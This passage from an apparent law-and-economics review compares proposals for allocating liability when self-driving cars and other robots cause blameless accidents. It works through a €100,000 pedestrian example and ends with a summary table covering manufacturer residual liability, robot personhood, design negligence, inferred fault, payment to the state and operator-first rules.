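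None of this works on a manufacturer that has gone out of business. Pi and his co-authors therefore suggest that courts treat the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself. They also suggest periodic inspections, because some operators won't know how old their robot is. Inspectors would withdraw approval from dangerous machines. These measures would take old robots out of service, but a newer robot could still cause an accident after its manufacturer had gone out of business. If the operator and the victim were both careful, the victim would bear the loss, just as under a negligence rule.

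### Robots without operators, and accidents without robots

The model leaves out robots with no human operator, but the co-authors explain in a footnote how the rule would treat them. The manufacturer would be strictly liable unless the victim was negligent, or simply strictly liable if the victim was also riding in a fully autonomous car. This is clear when one company makes the whole robot, but less clear when several companies are involved, because the co-authors treat the manufacturer as a single party and leave it to divide the loss internally. *Embodied AI* (2025) raises the case of a new AI model running on an older robot, where the original manufacturer may have had nothing to do with the software that caused the harm.

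Parisi extends the rule beyond robots. Under his "third-party residual liability", whoever controls the surroundings pays when neither the injurer nor the victim was negligent. If two careful swimmers collide in a pool, the pool's operator pays. A toll road company would pay for blameless accidents caused by the state of the road. It could recover the cost through a charge per mile, and it would have a reason to install cameras that catch careless drivers. He thinks residual liability should fall on the party best able to influence everyone else's behaviour.

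The extension conflicts with the original rule. Suppose a self-driving car skids on a slippery stretch of toll road and hits someone, and nobody was careless. The original rule makes the car's manufacturer pay, while Parisi's version would also justify charging the road company. If the two companies split the loss, each has less reason to prevent the next accident. Parisi writes that the right choice depends on which precaution reduces the risk most cost-effectively. Somebody would then have to compare resurfacing the road with improving the car, the kind of technical judgement the co-authors wanted to spare the courts.

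## How other legal scholars would assign the loss

A self-driving car injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of €100,000. Nothing malfunctioned, but the car reacted badly to a situation its designers had not foreseen. The operator had maintained the car and ignored no warnings, and the pedestrian was crossing the road carefully. Under the rule Pi and his co-authors propose, the manufacturer pays the pedestrian €100,000. Other scholars would collect the money from the car itself or from the operator, leave the loss with the pedestrian, or have the manufacturer pay the state. Most of them wrote before the rule appeared in 2021, so they do not discuss it, but some of their arguments count against it.

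### Making the car pay

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, describes what was probably the first US lawsuit to accuse a robot of negligence. In December 2017, a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes in San Francisco, then returned to its original lane and hit a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson. His complaint accused the car, rather than the person in the driver's seat, of driving negligently, but the defendant was General Motors because a car isn't a legal person.

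Pi and his co-authors name Horst Eidenmüller, a law professor at Oxford, and Carroll as scholars who would make robots legal persons, but Eidenmüller's position is conditional. In *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017), he argues that whether robots should have this status depends on a society's "deep normative structure", meaning its basic idea of what is good. He thinks a utilitarian society, which judges laws by the total benefit they produce, should treat smart robots like humans in the not too distant future, with legal personality and the power to hold property. In a post on Oxford's law faculty blog, he contrasts this with a humanitarian or Kantian society, which does not assume that the policy with the greatest utility is the better one. Such a society could refuse robots legal personality even if granting it were useful.

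He also thinks that existing legal categories, with some refinement, can deal with robots sensibly, so even his case for personhood in a utilitarian society doesn't rest on a failure of liability law. Pi and his co-authors compare total costs and benefits, as a utilitarian would, and their rule doesn't require personhood. That is some evidence against the case for personhood in a utilitarian society, but only with regard to accidents. A utilitarian might want robots to own property for other reasons, such as making trade easier.

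If the car that hit the pedestrian were a legal person and strictly liable, the pedestrian could collect only what the car owned, unless the law made a human or a company cover the rest. If the law treated the car exactly like a human driver, the pedestrian might get nothing, because human drivers usually pay only for negligence. To decide whether the car was negligent, a court would have to decide how a reasonable robot would have driven. Guerra and colleagues suggest future research on this "reasonable robot" standard, although they doubt that negligence means anything when applied to an algorithm.

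Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, treat personhood as a practical device for simplifying legal relations. In their view, giving a machine this status does not imply that it is alive or matters morally. They would decide whether to grant it separately for each class of machine, based on its effects.

A self-driving car seems a poor candidate for legal personhood on that test. It has a number plate, an owner and usually an insurer, so the pedestrian already knows whom to claim against. An AI program that strangers download, modify and run on their own computers is a better candidate. A victim may be unable to find the operator, and if several developers wrote parts of the program, there is no single manufacturer of the kind the co-authors assume. Registering the program as a legal person with compulsory insurance would give the victim one defendant. But somebody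 would have to register it and pay the premiums, and victims could already have found anyone willing to do that.

Personhood can also be partial. A legislature could let a robot conclude contracts for its owner without letting it own property or be sued. That might be useful in business, but it wouldn't help the pedestrian.

Pizzetti writes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU still treats even the most advanced AI systems as products. Pizzetti nevertheless considers the legal status of robots an open question.

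### Judging the design

Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, would keep negligence but apply it to the design stage. In his unfinished draft *Automatorts* (2019), he argues that it makes no sense to ask whether an algorithm took due care just before a crash, but a court can ask whether the algorithm's designers prepared it for enough situations.

In his model, a self-driving car avoids every accident in the situations its designers anticipated and behaves more or less randomly in all others. If the designers have covered 90% of situations, the pedestrian is safe in those and has to look out for himself in the other 10%. Each additional situation costs more to cover than the last, so eventually covering another isn't worth the cost. A manufacturer that has reached this point is not negligent. If the manufacturer in the example has reached it, it pays nothing and the pedestrian bears the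 €100,000 loss.

Talley found that ordinary damages may not be enough to get manufacturers to this point. Suppose that in each uncovered situation a careful pedestrian puts €20 worth of time and effort into avoiding the car, and still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a €100,000 injury. Covering the situation would save €100 in expected injuries and €20 in care, or €120 in total. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries saves only the €100, so missing the standard and paying damages may be cheaper. Talley would raise the damages to €120,000, so that the manufacturer's expected payment is €120.

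Guerra and colleagues reply that their rule is simpler and more practical. It does spare the court from deciding how many situations a car should be able to handle. Talley's draft also leaves out activity levels, which are one of the main reasons the co-authors prefer their rule to negligence.

But the two proposals are closer than this reply suggests. Talley also examined strict liability with a defence of victim negligence, which is what the co-authors' rule becomes when a car has no operator. It was the only rule he compared that worked both for accidents between humans and for accidents involving self-driving cars, though it also required the higher damages. Guerra and colleagues don't include such an increase, and their rule has the same weakness if courts demand less care from people as robots improve. The manufacturer can charge operators more for a robot that needs less supervision,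 but it can't charge pedestrians for the benefit of having to take less care.

Talley also worries about strict liability without a victim-negligence defence. People may step in front of a self-driving car because they expect it to stop, and they have less reason to be careful if they will be compensated regardless. He lists Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina among the states that have refused to apply their ordinary victim-negligence rules to product claims. The co-authors' rule avoids this problem because a careless victim bears the loss.

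Talley also argues that fewer people will switch to self-driving cars if those cars are strictly liable, which is harder for Guerra and colleagues to answer. Human drivers are liable only for negligence, so victims bear the cost of blameless accidents. Under strict liability, the users of self-driving cars would bear that cost. Suppose a careful human driver causes €300 a year in blameless accidents, and a self-driving car causes €200. Society would save €100 a year if the driver switched, but the driver, who pays nothing for these accidents now, would pay €200 through the manufacturer's fees. Guerra and colleagues' model omits this effect because it compares safer robots with more dangerous ones, not robots with human drivers. A legislature could solve the problem by making human drivers strictly liable too, but that would be a much larger reform.

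Pi and his co-authors thank Talley and two referees for suggesting extensions to their model, including imperfect markets and a programmer separate from the manufacturer.

### Inferring fault from the crash

The co-authors reject negligence for manufacturers because courts don't know what safer software would have cost or achieved. Casey, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, thinks scholars exaggerate this difficulty, since courts judge human drivers without understanding how the brain works. Courts also managed without strict liability in the early days of motoring, when lawyers argued that drivers of "devil wagons" should be strictly liable, like the keepers of vicious dogs.

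Casey would rely on *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a court infer fault from the circumstances of an accident. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by, who had no direct evidence of what had gone wrong inside. The judge accepted the accident itself as evidence of negligence. More recently, an Oklahoma jury used the same reasoning to award $3 million against Toyota over a car that had suddenly accelerated, although the claimants couldn't find the exact error in its software.

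Self-driving cars should make such inferences easier, because their cameras, radar and other sensors record what happened. In the example, the recording shows that neither the operator nor the pedestrian was careless. That gives the pedestrian enough of a case that the manufacturer must respond. If the manufacturer produces evidence that it was not at fault, the pedestrian bears the loss. Otherwise, the jury can make the manufacturer pay the €100,000. In most US states the jury may draw the inference but doesn't have to, so a manufacturer that offers no evidence might still win.

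Casey's evidence that his method works comes from California, which requires manufacturers to report accidents involving self-driving cars. Between 2014 and September 2018, 86 accidents happened while the car was driving itself. Casey reports that somebody was found responsible every time, and that the car was at fault in only two. This record gives his method limited support, because his examples include human drivers who rear-ended a car at a stop sign or traffic light, and nobody needs to understand software to decide those cases. A case like the pedestrian accident, in which no human was careless, would test his method.

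Casey also describes a case where a quick inference may have gone wrong. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. After watching a low-quality video, the police chief in effect cleared the company, saying Herzberg had come "from the shadows". Casey warns against comparing robots directly with human drivers, because darkness is a more reasonable excuse for a human than for a car with radar.

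Casey's approach would often produce the same result as manufacturer residual liability. The main difference is that the manufacturer could also avoid paying by showing that its own design was reasonable, whereas under the co-authors' rule it has to show that the operator or the victim was careless. Casey's approach therefore gives the manufacturer little reason to do better than courts expect. His argument that courts can cope with complicated machines doesn't answer this objection.

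### Paying the state

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, agrees with the co-authors that courts are badly placed to judge designs. A court would struggle to decide, for instance, whether a car's sensors should be able to detect black ice. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Shavell therefore proposes making either the owner or the manufacturer strictly liable, with no defences. Unusually, the liable party would pay the state.

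Shavell's reason comes from collisions between two self-driving cars. If each car has one passenger and each passenger loses €100,000, the accident costs €200,000. If each manufacturer must compensate the passenger in the other car, it pays €100,000 and recovers this from its customers through a fee per mile. Because passengers are compensated for their own losses, each customer takes account of only the €100,000 charged through the fee, which is half of the harm. Without any liability, each would bear their own €100,000, which is also half. Shavell concludes that ordinary strict liability does no more to prevent these accidents than no liability at all.

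If the manufacturers pay the state instead, nobody compensates the passengers. Each customer faces the full cost of the accident, €100,000 through the fee and €100,000 in uncompensated injuries. Customers therefore have the right incentive to buy safer cars and to travel less. They also have a reason to avoid dangerous routes and bad weather if the fee reflects those risks. The co-authors' usage fee could give them that reason too, but only if it varied with the conditions instead of being the same for every trip.

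Pi and his co-authors' theory fails to cover collisions that hurt both sides, because in their model one party causes the harm and another suffers it.

However, Shavell's claim that liability makes no difference assumes that buyers know how safe each car is. In his model, they choose a level of safety and pay for it. Guerra and colleagues think buyers usually can't tell how safe a car is. In that case, a manufacturer with no liability has little reason to spend money on safety, and making it pay for half the harm is a large improvement.

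The pedestrian accident is simpler because only one side is hurt. Under Shavell's rule, the manufacturer pays €100,000 to the state, and the pedestrian has to rely on their own insurance. Because pedestrians bear their own losses, they have more reason to spend less time near dangerous traffic than they would under the co-authors' rule. Shavell's own reasoning suggests that this advantage is small. Writing about accidents outside the world of self-driving cars, he says that strict liability with a defence of victim negligence may provide "tolerably good incentives" when the injurer suffers little harm. That is the co-authors' rule for a car without an operator, and a car that hits a pedestrian suffers little harm.

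Guerra and colleagues object to paying the state for two reasons. They think blameless victims ought to receive the money, and they point out that victims who can't collect anything have no reason to sue. Shavell had anticipated both objections. He argued that people can insure themselves against injury, and that insurance compensates them more cheaply than the courts do. He also argued that the state can learn of accidents without lawsuits, because self-driving cars will record them electronically and the state can require the systems to report them.

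The second answer works for cars but not for robots in general. If a surgical robot injures a patient, everyone else who knows about it may work for the hospital. Shavell accepts that people would try to hide accidents to avoid paying the state, which is one reason he hesitates to recommend his rule more widely. The first answer works only for people who have insurance. An uninsured pedestrian bears the €100,000 loss while the state receives that amount. If the legislature applied the rule to pedestrians as well, the injured pedestrian would even owe the state for the dent in the car, and few legislators would probably vote for that.

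### Making the operator pay first

A reviewer of the co-authors' second paper suggested reversing their rule, so that the operator would be strictly liable unless the manufacturer was negligent. In the example, the operator would pay the pedestrian €100,000. This would give operators a direct reason not to use the car too much, without a usage fee.

Guerra and colleagues reply that the manufacturer would lose much of its incentive to improve the car. They mention that operators could in theory restore that incentive by refusing to buy a car unless the manufacturer insured them against accidents caused by poor quality, but doubt that this would work well, because quality is harder to measure than mileage. Somebody buying one car couldn't negotiate such cover, though a taxi company ordering 1,000 probably could.

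They also distinguish their rule from one that Hay and Spier proposed in 2005 for dangerous products such as firearms. Under that rule, the user is strictly liable and the manufacturer covers whatever the user can't pay. If the operator had only €30,000, the manufacturer would owe the other €70,000. The co-authors say this rule creates different incentives from theirs, but part of it would be a useful addition. Their own rule leaves victims uncompensated when a careless operator has no money. Making the manufacturer cover that shortfall would compensate those victims and give the manufacturer a reason to insist that its customers have insurance.

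The table applies each proposal to the pedestrian accident, assuming that the manufacturer's design was reasonable and that everyone can pay unless stated otherwise.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the pedestrian receives | Whose behaviour it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer residual liability (Guerra and colleagues) | Manufacturer | €100,000 | Manufacturer, and operator if there is a usage fee |
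| Robot as legal person (Eidenmüller, for utilitarian societies), if strictly liable | The car | Up to what the car owns | Whoever loses money when the car pays |
| Negligence in design (Talley) | Nobody | Nothing | Manufacturer, up to the legal standard, and pedestrian |
| Strict liability with a victim-negligence defence and higher damages (Talley) | Manufacturer | €120,000 | Manufacturer and pedestrian |
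| Inferred fault (Casey) | Manufacturer, unless it shows that it was not at fault | €100,000 or nothing | Manufacturer, up to the legal standard |
| Strict liability to the state (Shavell) | Manufacturer or owner | Nothing, apart from their own insurance | Manufacturer, owner and pedestrian |
| Operator strictly liable unless the manufacturer was negligent | Operator | €100,000 | Operator, and manufacturer up to the legal standard |
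| Manufacturer covers insolvent users (Hay and Spier) | Operator, then manufacturer | €100,000 | Operator, and manufacturer if operators may be unable to pay |
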